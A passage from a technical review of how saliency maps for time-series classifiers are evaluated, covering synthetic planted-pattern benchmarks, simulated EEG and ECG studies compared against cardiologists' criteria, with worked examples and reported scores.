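A frequency map can be as uninformative about a click as a time map is about a rhythm. If the signal and the filter are both [0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0], the time map has a single nonzero score, a 1 at the fourth sample. The frequency map spreads this score over all five frequencies, with 0.25 on each of the middle three and 0.125 on each of the lowest and highest. An analyst who saw only the frequency map might conclude that the network uses no particular pattern.

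Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, argue that any reversible transformation of the signal can serve as the domain for an explanation. One domain they propose is the differences between successive samples, where zero means "no change". This suits an ECG, where the trace between beats is flat but not necessarily at zero. They suggest choosing the domain automatically, for instance by taking the one with the sparsest map. But on a set of recordings from electrical appliances, the frequency map was sparser by the usual entropy measure, while the time map was sparser by their own measure. A sparse map is also not necessarily correct, and Kechris and colleagues warn that a badly chosen domain gives clean-looking but misleading maps.

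The choice can be hard even for an expert, as the bearing shows. A pitted outer ring produces 108 bursts a second, each ringing at a much higher frequency. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts* (2023) describes the sign experts look for as a high-frequency resonance modulated at the fault rate. If the ringing is near 3,000 Hz, the spectrum has peaks at multiples of 108 Hz around that value, such as 2,916, 3,024 and 3,132 Hz, and may have little energy at 108 Hz itself. A frequency map could therefore be faithful to a network that measures the fault rate and still show nothing at 108 Hz. Engineers usually extract the envelope, the outline of the bursts, and take its spectrum, which does peak at 108 Hz. But the methods above require a transform with an inverse, and this one has none because the envelope alone does not determine the original signal.

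### Resolution and phase

A time-frequency map shows when an event occurs and at what frequency, but neither exactly. Short windows, like short filters, separate frequencies poorly. In the bearing signal, where the bursts are 111 samples apart, a 64-sample window separates the bursts but merges the peaks in the spectrum, and a 1,200-sample window does the opposite. Wavelets use long windows for low frequencies and short ones for high frequencies. *Fiber Bundle Networks* (2025) notes that this distributes the uncertainty differently without removing it. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) recommends wavelets for audio because they separate sudden sounds from slowly varying ones.

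Window length can change the result considerably. In a four-frequency test by Vielhaben and colleagues, the share of relevance on the right frequencies for the same network was 0.94 with a window covering the whole signal, 0.80 with windows half as long, 0.67 with a quarter and 0.36 with a tenth. On a set of ECGs, Chung and colleagues found that removing the top cell lowered the class probability by 0.060 with windows of 64 samples and by 0.159 with windows of 128, probably in part because a longer window removes more of the signal.

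Phase is harder to display. Delaying the eight-sample wave by one sample, to [0, 1, 0, -1, 0, 1, 0, -1], lowers the filter's score from 4 to 0, and delaying it by two lowers the score to −4. The two-cycle wave has the same amplitude in all three signals, but its relevance is 4, 0 and −4, and a frequency map does not show why. Networks that slide a filter along the signal and average the result avoid this problem, because the filter lines up with the wave at some position whatever the delay.

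Phase matters most for networks that detect the shape of a signal. A click is a sum of waves whose peaks coincide at one sample. With the same amplitudes but random phases, the waves add up to noise. Inspection layers combine the relevance of each coefficient's real and imaginary parts into one number, and masking removes amplitude and phase together, so neither method shows whether a network's prediction depends on the peaks lining up. An analyst can test this by randomizing the phases of a recording, keeping the amplitudes, and checking whether the prediction changes.

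## Tests on synthetic signals with a planted answer

Deletion and randomisation tests compare a saliency map with the network's behaviour, because nobody knows in advance which parts of a real ECG or engine recording a network will use. With synthetic signals, a researcher can decide which part carries the class by adding a class-dependent pattern to background noise and recording its position. The researcher then trains a network to classify the signals. Since the rest of each signal is unrelated to the class, a network that classifies new signals correctly must be using at least some of the planted pattern, and the researcher can check whether the saliency maps mark that pattern.

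### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of the marked values that belong to the planted pattern, and recall is the share of the planted pattern that the map marks. Suppose a recording has three channels and four time steps, the pattern occupies steps 2 and 3 of channel A, and a saliency method gives these scores:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
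| Channel B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the researcher marks the two highest scores, 4 and 3, only one of the marked values is planted, so precision is 1/2. One of the two planted values is missed, so recall is also 1/2. Marking the three highest scores raises precision to 2/3 and recall to 1. Because the result depends on the cut-off, researchers usually try many cut-offs and report the area under the resulting curve.

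They can also evaluate time and channel separately. The two highest scores are both at step 2, where part of the pattern lies, so the precision for time is 1. These scores are in channels A and B, but only A contains the pattern, so the precision for channels is 1/2.

### Maps that mix up time and channel

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020; a different group from Ismail Fawaz and colleagues) was the first systematic comparison of this kind for signals with several channels. Each recording had 50 channels and 50 time steps. The researchers added 1 to every value in a chosen block for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. In some datasets the block stayed in the middle, and in others it moved from recording to recording. The block covered more than 35% of all values in the normal version and less than 10% in the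 small version. Other datasets had a pattern in only a few time steps or a few channels, or made the class depend on the block's position instead of its sign. Combining these layouts with seven kinds of background, from plain noise to noisy waves, gave 70 datasets.

The researchers trained an LSTM, an LSTM with an attention mechanism over earlier inputs, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer. They reported results only for networks with accuracy above 95%. They compared ten saliency methods against random rankings. The ten included gradients, integrated gradients, several forms of occlusion, and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and traces the difference back to the input.

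No method was clearly better than the rest, and in many cases the maps were hardly better than random ones. The type of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of method did. For the LSTM, masking the values that a method ranked highest reduced accuracy no faster than masking random values. Most methods found the right time steps but marked nearly every channel at those steps, so recall for channels was very high and precision very low.

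Two further experiments suggest that the combination of time and channels causes the problem. When the researchers gave an image classifier the same recordings as 50-by-50-pixel images, its maps did separate the informative channels from the others. They also trained a temporal convolutional network on images of handwritten digits. The maps were readable when each image formed a single channel of 784 steps, but harder to interpret when it formed two channels of 392 steps or 28 channels of 28 steps.

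Ismail and colleagues call the exact mechanism an open question, but a very small network shows one possible mechanism. Suppose the network adds two channels at each time step, subtracts 1, applies a ReLU and sums the results over time. Channel A contains [0, 3, 0] and channel B contains only zeros. The ReLU is active only at step 2, where the gradient is 1 for both channels. The gradient map therefore highlights the right time step but marks the empty channel as strongly as the one with the signal. Multiplying the gradient by the input would solve the problem here, but not if channel B contained noise.

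### Temporal saliency rescaling

Ismail and colleagues proposed a two-step correction, temporal saliency rescaling, that works with any saliency method:

1. Set all channels at time step *t* to zero, calculate the map again, and add up the absolute changes in all its scores. The total is the relevance of the time step.
2. For each time step whose relevance exceeds a threshold, set one channel at a time to zero and add up the changes in the same way. The total is the relevance of the channel.

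The final score of a value is the relevance of its time step multiplied by the relevance of its channel at that step. In the small network, setting step 2 to zero switches off the ReLU and changes two scores from 1 to 0, so the step's relevance is 2. The other steps have a relevance of 0. Setting only channel A to zero at step 2 has the same effect, so A's relevance is also 2, while setting only channel B to zero changes nothing, so B's relevance is 0. The final scores at step 2 are 2 × 2 = 4 for A and 2 × 0 = 0 for B.

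The table shows results for the temporal convolutional network. Precision and recall are areas under the curve. The accuracy column gives the area under the curve of the network's accuracy, in percent, as the researchers masked more of the highest-scoring values, so lower is better.

| | Precision, fixed block | Recall, fixed block | Accuracy, fixed block | Precision, moving block | Recall, moving block | Accuracy, moving block |
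|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.328 | 0.457 | 64.90 | 0.229 | 0.394 | 95.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.300 | 0.451 | 64.00 | 0.247 | 0.395 | 92.90 |
| DeepLIFT with Shapley values | 0.344 | 0.452 | 68.30 | 0.288 | 0.435 | 94.05 |
| Gradient with rescaling | 0.381 | 0.471 | 62.20 | 0.326 | 0.456 | 84.00 |

Rescaling improved the gradient map on every measure, but its precision is still low. The block covers more than 35% of the values, so a random map should have roughly that precision. On the fixed block, the plain gradient map is at about this level, and the rescaled map is only a little above it.

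The recall figures are less informative because Ismail and colleagues weighted each value by its saliency score. Their recall is the total score of the marked planted values divided by the total score of all planted values. A planted value with a score of zero adds nothing to either total, so missing it does not lower recall. The researchers also set each cut-off as a share of the map's total score. Under these definitions, a perfect map and a random one would both have an area of about 0.5.

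Rescaling also takes a lot of computation. If a tenth of the 50 time steps pass the threshold, each recording needs 50 + 5 × 50 = 300 maps instead of one. Rescaling did not improve SmoothGrad, and a rescaled gradient map would be blank for a purely linear network, because the network's gradient is the same for every input.

Another approach is to change the network instead of the map. In *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021) trained networks while repeatedly replacing the inputs that had the smallest gradients with random values, and penalised the network if its output changed. They report higher precision and recall on multichannel time series with no loss of accuracy, although on an image dataset each pass through the training data took 75 seconds instead of 24. Because the method works during training, it can't explain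 a network that is already in use.

### Simulated EEG

A constant added to a block of noise is not much like a real signal. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, used a simulator that places sources of activity in a realistic model of the head and calculates what each scalp electrode would record. They generated one-second recordings with 62 channels and 250 samples, and set three tasks:

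- In the timing task, the network had to distinguish four brief waves that differed in when they occurred, whether they pointed up or down, or where in the brain they came from.
- In the frequency task, the recording contained a burst of activity in one of four bands between 3 and 58 Hz.
- In the location task, the source was in either the left or the right hemisphere.

The network had five convolutional layers over time followed by one across the electrodes. At the lowest noise level, it classified at least 98% of the recordings correctly in every task. At the highest level, its accuracy was 74% for timing and 42% for frequency, against 25% by chance, and 72% for location, against 50% by chance.

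Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal compared twelve methods. For timing and frequency, they measured the share of a map's total score that fell inside the planted activity, a weighted precision without a cut-off. For location, they measured how closely the map resembled the true pattern of strengths across the scalp, because activity from a single source reaches every electrode. They also recalculated the maps after randomising the labels and, separately, the network's weights.

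DeepLIFT gave the best overall results, closely followed by layer-wise relevance propagation and gradient times input. The maps from all three changed when the researchers randomised labels or weights. Plain gradients, the most common choice in EEG studies according to the researchers' literature review, often located the activity well. But their maps changed little after randomisation, so their apparent success may come more from the recording than from what the network had learned.

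Grad-CAM was among the best methods for location but poor for timing. Pooling shortens the output of the last convolutional layer, and stretching the Grad-CAM map back to the length of the recording blurs it. Grad-CAM's performance also fell faster than other methods' as noise increased.

The frequency results are weaker evidence than they appear. The score measures whether the map marks the burst, not whether it reveals the burst's frequency. The bursts filled 400 to 600 milliseconds of each one-second recording, so a random map would score about 0.5. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal counted a method as sensitive if its average score exceeded 0.55, which is barely above chance. The same threshold is much more demanding in the timing task, where the waves lasted 50 to 100 milliseconds.

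### Classes defined by a hidden property

Two classes may differ in a property of the whole signal, such as its main frequency or trend, rather than in a particular stretch. *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance*, a workshop paper, reported that saliency methods fail systematically in such cases. *What about the Latent Space?* (Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi, 2023) extended the work with ten experiments on artificial single-channel signals made of one or ten sine waves plus noise.

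In four of the ten experiments, the class depended on a short shape that covered a fifth of the signal, at the beginning, in the middle, at the end or in a random position. In the other six, it depended on a hidden property of the main wave (its frequency, phase or amplitude). The researchers applied integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and Kernel SHAP to several recurrent and convolutional networks. When the class depended on a hidden property, none of the methods produced maps that a person could interpret. The researchers also tested the methods on vibration recordings from bearings, where they knew which hidden properties mattered.

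The networks had often learned these properties well. *What about the Latent Space?* reports that the temporal convolutional network classified 96% of signals correctly by frequency, 98% by phase and almost 100% by amplitude. The plain LSTM reached only 52% on phase, so it had learned almost nothing about phase that its maps could show.

Precision and recall are of little use for these signals, because the sine wave that determines the class runs through every time point. Any map, even a random one, therefore has a precision of 1. It makes more sense to judge a map by whether it shows which property of the wave mattered, but a score for each time point cannot show that.

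Schröder and colleagues consider integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and the attention mechanism the best candidates for further development. For now, they advise starting with several methods of different kinds. If the maps highlight one segment, the network probably relies on a local shape. If the maps make no sense, counterfactuals may help, since a similar signal from the other class can show a difference in the height or timing of a peak. The next steps are to measure the maps' faithfulness and, if it is poor, to use a network with built-in attention. An analyst who already suspects a property can extract it first and train the network on it. If the property is a frequency, frequency maps avoid this retraining.

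A single highlighted segment may reflect the type of network rather than a local shape in the signal, as with the LSTM maps that Balestra and colleagues examined.

### Steps, pulses and waves

More recent work has returned to local patterns and found that even these are hard to score. Baer and colleagues planted a step, a pulse, a sine wave or a ramp in noise 150 samples long. The two classes differed only in the pattern's height or in its length, which was 30 or 60 samples. The researchers trained two convolutional networks on each of the eight datasets and made maps with plain gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion. They corrected the area under the precision-recall curve for chance:

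corrected area = (area − *p*)/(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of samples that belong to the pattern. A random map scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1. If the pattern covers 40% of the signal, for example, an area of 0.7 becomes 0.5.

In seven of the eight datasets, the maps located the pattern better for the class in which it was higher or longer. For sine waves of different heights, occlusion maps of a residual network scored 0.68 for the higher wave and 0.31 for the lower one. Deletion tests gave the other class better scores in six of the eight datasets. For individual recordings, the rank correlation between the location and deletion scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

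Baer and colleagues take the first result to mean that saliency methods work better for some classes than for others. A difference in pattern length could also explain it. Part of the evidence for a short pattern is that it stops after 30 samples, so the network may well use the noise just after it. A faithful map would mark this noise, and the test would count that as an error.

When the classes were steps of different lengths, both networks classified every test signal correctly, but integrated gradients scored −0.10 for the longer step, slightly worse than chance. Baer and colleagues suggest that the maps concentrate on the points where the level changes. For example, if a map marks five samples on either side of both edges of a 60-sample step, only 10 of the 20 marked samples lie inside the step, so precision is 1/2 and recall is 1/6. But a network can tell a long step from a short one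 by the distance between its edges, and if it does, such a map would be faithful despite its low score.

### What the network learned instead

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, criticise the earlier benchmark for assuming that a network uses all of the planted pattern and nothing else. A network may need only part of the pattern, or may use values outside it. They also object that a network can solve the task from an average, without learning how the signal changes over time.

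The simplest version of Ismail and colleagues' data, a fixed block in independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, shows how much this matters. Each value in the block averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, so the sign of a single value gives the right class 84% of the time. The sign of the mean of three values is right 96% of the time, and the sign of the mean of nine is right 99.9% of the time. The block contains at least 875 of the 2,500 values. A network could therefore pass the 95% accuracy threshold using only three values from the block, and a faithful map would then mark at most about 0.3% of it.

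At the other extreme, a network could average all 2,500 values. The average is about +0.35 or −0.35, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 0.02, so the classes hardly ever overlap. A faithful map of this network would mark every value equally, and its precision would be about 0.35, the same as a random map's.

A trained network probably falls somewhere between the two. When the block moves, averaging everything is a natural solution because it works wherever the block is. This may partly explain the low precision on the moving block, and why the network remained highly accurate even after the researchers masked many of the values that the gradient ranked highest. The benchmark's low scores therefore do not prove that the saliency methods failed. The difference between the temporal convolutional network and the image classifier is also ambiguous, since the two may have solved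 the task differently.

*On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (2025) describes a network that learned something the researchers had not planned. They planted a local shape, a frequency, or both, and compared maps in time with maps in frequency. Since no signal can be concentrated in both domains, two concentrated maps of the same prediction must show different features. The researchers expected such pairs only for recordings with both planted features, but also found them for recordings with just one. This was partly because a transformer had associated a supposedly irrelevant shape with one of the classes, and some methods highlighted that shape. Scoring those maps against the planted features would have marked them wrong, although they showed something the network used.

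A high score can also mislead, because a method that mostly traces the signal's outline will mark a planted pulse too. So it's worth repeating the test with the network's weights randomised, as Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal did.

### Making the answer unique

One remedy is to design a task that the network cannot solve with only part of the planted evidence. For example, a researcher could put one pulse in each of two channels, each pointing up or down at random, and let the class depend on whether they point the same way. Neither pulse alone predicts the class, so a network that does better than chance must use both, and a map that marks only one is wrong. Turbé and colleagues applied a similar principle to their synthetic data, which require the network to combine at least two channels and learn how the signals change over time. Such a design still doesn't determine which samples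 the network uses, because it may recognise each pulse from only a few.

The maps can also be scored by the network's behaviour instead of the planted position. Turbé and colleagues compared six methods on their synthetic data, ECGs and engine recordings by corrupting the highest-scoring samples and, separately, the lowest-scoring ones. One of their two measures is a harmonic mean of the two results, which is low if a method does poorly on either test. They also corrupted random parts of the signals during training, so the results apply to networks trained this way. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) adds a check on how widely the drop in the class score varies between recordings, since a good average can hide many poor maps.

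Synthetic data make this kind of test more reliable, because the researcher knows the distribution of the background and can replace part of a pattern with ordinary noise. The choice of replacement affects the result. In 2021, Ismail and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring pixels in images of handwritten digits with the true background, which is black, and measured the loss of accuracy. Two common alternatives, replacing the pixels with the average value and retraining the network on the altered images, did not give a similar accuracy curve. With signals, a researcher could replace parts of the planted pattern with background noise to find which ones the network needs, then score the maps against those parts.

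The most direct solution is to set the network's weights by hand, which removes the need to infer what it learned. Kechris and colleagues did this with their two-filter network and confirmed that the frequency map showed the right frequency. But knowing every weight does not determine a single correct map. The saliency methods disagreed about the spike filter's peak even though its three weights are known. A hand-built network shows which pattern a map should reveal, but not how much of the score each sample should get. It also lacks the overlapping and redundant units of a trained network, so a method that works on two filters may fail on several hundred.

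## Comparisons with the criteria experts use

Cardiology guidelines specify the part of the heartbeat on which each diagnosis depends, so researchers can check whether a network's saliency map marks the same part, even though real recordings don't have a known feature planted in them. A match shows that the explanation is plausible. Many researchers also conclude that the network has learned the criterion, but this follows only if nothing else is likely to have produced the match.

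### The textbook signs of two diagnoses

A standard ECG uses 10 electrodes to produce 12 leads, each of which records the heart's electrical activity from a different direction. Six are chest leads (V1 to V6) and six are limb leads (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF). The P-wave, QRS complex and T-wave look different in each lead.

Besides the missing P-waves and irregular beats, atrial fibrillation can produce small fibrillatory waves. They can mimic P-waves and are usually clearest in V1.

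In left bundle branch block, the fibres that carry the signal to the left lower chamber fail, so the chamber activates late. The QRS complex usually lasts longer than 120 milliseconds, with a deep S-wave (the downstroke after the R peak) in V1 and a broad, notched R-wave in the leads that record the heart from the left. The T-wave points the opposite way from the QRS complex (discordant) rather than the same way (concordant). A single beat can show this block, whereas several are needed to show irregular timing.

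### A classifier trained on two million ECGs

Bender, Beinecke and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification*, looked for these signs in a residual network that another team had trained on more than two million ECGs from a Brazilian telehealth service. They gave it 600 recordings from 11 Chinese hospitals, of which 200 showed atrial fibrillation, 200 showed left bundle branch block and 200 were normal. Each recording lasted about ten seconds and had 12 leads, with 4,096 samples per lead. They calculated integrated gradients for every sample, using a baseline of zeros, then averaged the scores over whole recordings, over leads and over heartbeats.

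The average attribution over a whole recording rose with the probability that the network gave to the diagnosis. Bender and colleagues list this among their findings, but integrated gradients guarantee it. The attributions add up to the network's output for the recording minus its output for the baseline, so with the same baseline every time, their average depends only on the output for the recording.

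The averages by lead are more informative. For both diagnoses, the average scores of patients and healthy people differed most in V1, where cardiologists look for fibrillatory waves and for the deep S-wave. The match with textbook criteria was weaker in the left-sided leads V4 to V6, where the typical score for bundle branch block was close to zero. The researchers suspect that the network never learned to detect the prolonged R-waves there.

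The researchers cut the recordings into heartbeats, aligned them and averaged both the trace and the scores. For atrial fibrillation, the QRS complex had the highest scores in patients. In healthy people, the P-waves had strongly negative scores, so a visible P-wave counted against the diagnosis. For bundle branch block, the wide QRS complex counted in favour of the diagnosis, and the concordant T-waves of healthy people counted against it. The patients' discordant T-waves had only small positive scores.

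The network seems to use signs of health more than signs of disease, but for the P-wave the baseline of zeros could explain this. A missing P-wave leaves the signal close to zero, so it can get a small score even if the network uses it. A discordant T-wave is far from zero, so its small score is better evidence that the network makes little use of it.

Bender and colleagues could not tell whether the R peaks mattered in atrial fibrillation because of their shape or their spacing. They assume that the network uses the spacing, since the QRS complex looks much the same in patients and healthy people. That is a reasonable guess, but they base it on what would be useful to a network, not on evidence from the maps.

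In individual recordings, the scores were often concentrated on noise or a drifting baseline. This happened in several cases of atrial fibrillation that the network missed and in one that it recognised with a probability of 0.90. Bender and colleagues also tried four versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which produced different maps. Some highlighted mainly the R peaks, while another highlighted mainly the waves between them and the artefacts. They preferred integrated gradients because the results were the "most distinct", which makes a map easier to read but isn't evidence that it is faithful.

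They repeated the analysis on PTB-XL, a German database recorded between 1989 and 1996 on different equipment, and got similar results. They conclude that the network learned "cardiology textbook knowledge".

### Eleven methods and the premature beat

Premature beats allow a more direct comparison, because an annotator can mark exactly which beats are abnormal. Suh, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram*, used a public set of single-lead recordings in which every beat has a label. Their residual network sorted eight-second excerpts into three classes: normal, at least one premature beat from the upper chambers, and at least one from the lower chambers. It classified 90% correctly. The researchers then compared eleven attribution methods on the abnormal excerpts that the network had recognised with a probability above 90%, using three scores:

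- For the localisation score, they counted the samples in the abnormal beats and selected the same number of highest-scoring samples from the map. The score is the number of samples in both sets divided by the number in either.
- The pointing game checks only whether the single highest-scoring sample lies in an abnormal beat.
- The degradation score is the deletion test already described, with each short window replaced by its own mean.

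| Method | Localisation | Pointing game | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Plain gradient | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Gradient times input | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.89 |

Grad-CAM came first on all three measures, and Suh and colleagues recommend it for ECGs. They do not explain its lead, which comes almost entirely from the localisation score. Integrated gradients did nearly as well on the other two.

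The localisation score favours maps that fill a whole beat. Suh and colleagues set the limits of a beat halfway to the neighbouring R peaks, so a beat includes the flat stretches on either side of its waves. Suppose an excerpt of 2,049 samples has one abnormal beat of 200 samples, and the network recognises it from the 25 samples of the QRS complex. If a map marks all 25 and its other 175 marked samples are random, about 15 of those would also fall inside the beat, giving a localisation score of 40/360, or 0.11. A smooth blur over the entire beat, of the kind Grad-CAM tends to produce, would score close to 1.

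Timing causes a further problem. A network may detect a premature beat from the shortened gap before it. Half of that gap belongs to the previous beat, so a faithful map could score lower for marking it.

The results for guided backpropagation equal those for the plain gradient to four decimal places on every measure, which also suggests a programming error. The results would match if the guided rule never took effect, and that would also affect Guided Grad-CAM, which depends on the same rule.

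### Cardiologists' markings

In more recent studies, cardiologists mark the evidence themselves. Gliner, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Clinically meaningful interpretability of an AI model for ECG classification*, calculated the gradient for each pixel in photographs of printed ECGs and compared the resulting maps with electrophysiologists' markings. The average correlation coefficient was 0.94 for premature beats from the lower chambers and 0.96 for atrial flutter, a rhythm disorder with a saw-tooth baseline. In an ECG without atrial fibrillation, the map for that diagnosis highlighted the P-waves, much as in Bender and colleagues' study.

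Such high agreement is surprising because cardiologists agree less closely with each other. In *Masked Training for Robust Arrhythmia Detection from Digitalized Multiple Layout ECG Images* (2025), two experienced cardiologists each chose the 20 most informative patches in 20 ECGs, half of them with atrial fibrillation. On average, 41.8% of their choices matched. The 20 patches with the highest attention in the researchers' transformer overlapped with one cardiologist's choices by 36.0% and with the other's by 20.5%.

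The overlap between the cardiologists gives a realistic upper limit, but the study doesn't give the overlap expected by chance as a lower limit. Two random selections of 20 patches would share 20% of their patches on average if the recording had 100 patches, and about 2% if it had 900. The 20.5% could therefore be well above chance or no better than chance, depending on how many patches each recording had.

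*Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues, 2026) has the same gap. Two experts, who did not know the diagnoses or the network's predictions, marked the relevant segments of 20 ECGs. The network had learned to separate normal from abnormal recordings and was right 83% of the time. The researchers measured how well the attribution maps matched the experts' segments using the Dice coefficient, twice the overlap divided by the combined size of the two marked areas. The best maps of the 12-lead signal reached 0.47. Averaging the attribution scores over the leads and projecting them onto a three-dimensional path of the heart's activity raised this to 0.56.

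An uninformative map that marks the whole signal has a Dice coefficient of 2*p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the share of the signal that the experts marked. That would be 0.47 if they marked 31%, and 0.56 if they marked 39%. Dobiczek and colleagues also chose the cut-off for each kind of map to maximise its Dice coefficient on the same 20 cases, so their Dice coefficients are probably somewhat too high.

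In the study by Dobiczek and colleagues, the maps matched the experts no worse when the network's diagnosis differed from the established one. For the projected maps, the coefficient was 0.57 when the diagnoses differed and 0.50 when they agreed. The researchers take this to mean that the map finds the right part of the signal even when the network's final step goes wrong. It could also mean that the match has little to do with how the network reaches its decision.

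### What a map of amplitude would score

Researchers often treat a match between an explanation and experts' criteria as evidence about what the network has learned. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) reports saliency maps that fit the known path of the heart's activation, and concludes that the network's internal representations reflect true conduction rather than spurious correlations. According to *BEAT-Net* (2026), a network's preference for the leads that experts favour "validates its diagnostic logic".

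This reasoning depends on the base rate, which is how often a map would match the criteria if the network had not learned them. For ECGs the base rate can be high because the QRS complex is both the tallest part of the trace and important for many diagnoses. For example, a beat might have a P-wave 0.15 millivolts high and 100 milliseconds long, a QRS complex of 1.2 millivolts and 90 milliseconds, and a T-wave of 0.3 millivolts and 160 milliseconds. If each wave is roughly a triangle, a map that copied the amplitude would give 63% of its total score to the QRS complex, 28% to the T-wave and 9% to the P-wave. If the scores were proportional to the square of the amplitude, the QRS complex would get 89%.

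*Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* reports that 61.4% of a network's relevance was on the QRS complex, 19.7% on the P-wave and 14.2% on the T-wave, and describes this as in line with clinical expectations. In the example, amplitude alone would give about the same share for the QRS complex but only about half the share for the P-wave. The P-wave result is therefore more interesting, although a proper comparison would need the amplitudes in that study's own recordings.

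Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Inspection*, measured base rates directly. They trained four networks on PTB-XL, one for each diagnosis, and two cardiologists defined the part of the heartbeat that the guidelines single out:

- In atrioventricular block, the signal passes too slowly from the upper to the lower chambers, and the evidence lies in the PR interval between the start of the P-wave and the start of the QRS complex.
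- In ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, the evidence lies in the ST segment, the low stretch between the QRS complex and the T-wave.
- In right and left bundle branch block, the evidence lies in the QRS complex itself.

They then calculated the percentage of each map's positive relevance that fell in the right region, across many heartbeats from correctly diagnosed patients. For comparison, they included random maps and the ECG itself, treated as a saliency map.

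| Map | Atrioventricular block | Ischaemia | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.0 | 38.1 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| The ECG itself | 12.2 | 35.1 | 60.7 | 46.5 |
| Plain gradient | 64.0 | 32.8 | 68.1 | 69.6 |
| Gradient times input | 56.9 | 47.7 | 90.0 | 85.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 28.1 | 29.0 | 96.2 | 80.6 |
| Relevance propagation | 50.4 | 4.6 | 97.0 | 93.9 |
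| Relevance propagation with SIGN | 71.4 | 63.8 | 87.0 | 75.3 |

Integrated gradients matched the guidelines very well for bundle branch blocks, but did worse than a random map for the other two diagnoses, where the evidence lies in low parts of the trace. A researcher who tested it only on bundle branch blocks would have missed this failure. The size of its scores also closely followed the size of the signal, with an average rank correlation of 0.69. Nine of the 13 methods in the study did worse than chance for at least one diagnosis.

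The ECG's own score of 46.5% for left bundle branch block probably understates how well an amplitude map can do. Gumpfer and colleagues counted only positive values, so the deep S-waves in V1 did not contribute. A map of absolute amplitude would have been a stricter baseline.

These results weaken one part of Bender and colleagues' case. Bender and colleagues used integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros, so high scores on the QRS complex would be expected for almost any ECG network. The high scores on R peaks in atrial fibrillation are especially doubtful evidence, because the shape of the R peaks is not among the textbook signs of that disorder.

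The low scores for ischaemia could still be correct if the network ignored the ST segment. Gumpfer and colleagues reply that, for the same network and recordings, relevance propagation assigned 4.6% of its relevance to that segment and its SIGN version assigned 63.8%. They argue that the network's behaviour cannot explain both figures. SIGN replaces each sample's value in the calculation with +1 if it is positive or −1 if it is negative. For the spike filter [-1, 2, -1] and the signal [1, 3, 1], gradient times input gives the peak a score six times the size of its neighbours' scores. With SIGN, the peak's score is twice the size of its neighbours', which matches the ratio of the filter's weights.

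SIGN removes a known distortion, but its better match with the guidelines doesn't show that its maps are faithful. Gumpfer and colleagues say that they measured plausibility and did not test faithfulness. It would be circular to choose a method because its maps match the guidelines and then cite the match as proof that the network follows them.

### Negative scores and a second database

The P-wave is small, and its scores in Bender and colleagues' study were negative. Gumpfer and colleagues counted only positive relevance in patients, so their study doesn't test that result.

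The minus sign alone is weak evidence, however. When the network gives a healthy recording a lower score for atrial fibrillation than it gives the blank baseline, the integrated gradients must add up to a negative number. If that total were divided among the samples in proportion to their amplitude, every wave would get a negative score, including the P-wave. The better evidence is that the P-waves stood out in the averaged plots despite their small size. In the example beat, the P-wave would get 9% of the total if scores were proportional to amplitude, and less than 2% if they were proportional to amplitude squared. Bender and colleagues don't report the actual share, though doing so would have made the argument much stronger.

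The contrast between the two diagnoses is also hard to explain by amplitude. The healthy recordings were the same in both analyses, so a map that depended only on the signal could not change with the diagnosis. Yet the P-waves stood out in the comparison with atrial fibrillation, and the T-waves in the comparison with bundle branch block. Part of this contrast may come from the choice of leads, since the researchers plotted V1 for atrial fibrillation and aVL for bundle branch block, and the waves have different heights in each. Plotting both diagnoses for the same lead would show whether it does.

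The agreement between the Chinese and German recordings makes it unlikely that the pattern comes from one hospital's equipment or patients. It does less to rule out bias in the method, because the QRS complex is tall in every ECG database and the researchers used the same network and baseline throughout. The choice of baseline strongly affects the scores. When Getnet and colleagues used a person's resting ECG instead of zeros, the P- and T-waves scored higher than the QRS complex, though for a different task.

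Retraining the network would be a useful further check. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses on more than 870,000 ECGs, changing only the random starting weights. All the classifiers were accurate, but for most methods the maps from different runs had an average correlation of only 0.41 to 0.65. SmoothGrad was the most consistent, at 0.82. Grad-CAM, which Suh and colleagues recommend, varied the most from case to case. SmoothGrad's maps kept some of their pattern even after the researchers randomised all the weights, which makes its consistency less impressive.

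Equally accurate networks may have learned different features, in which case their maps should differ. A match between one network's map and the guidelines may not hold for another network trained on the same data, whether or not the two learned the same features.

### Brain rhythms and earthquakes

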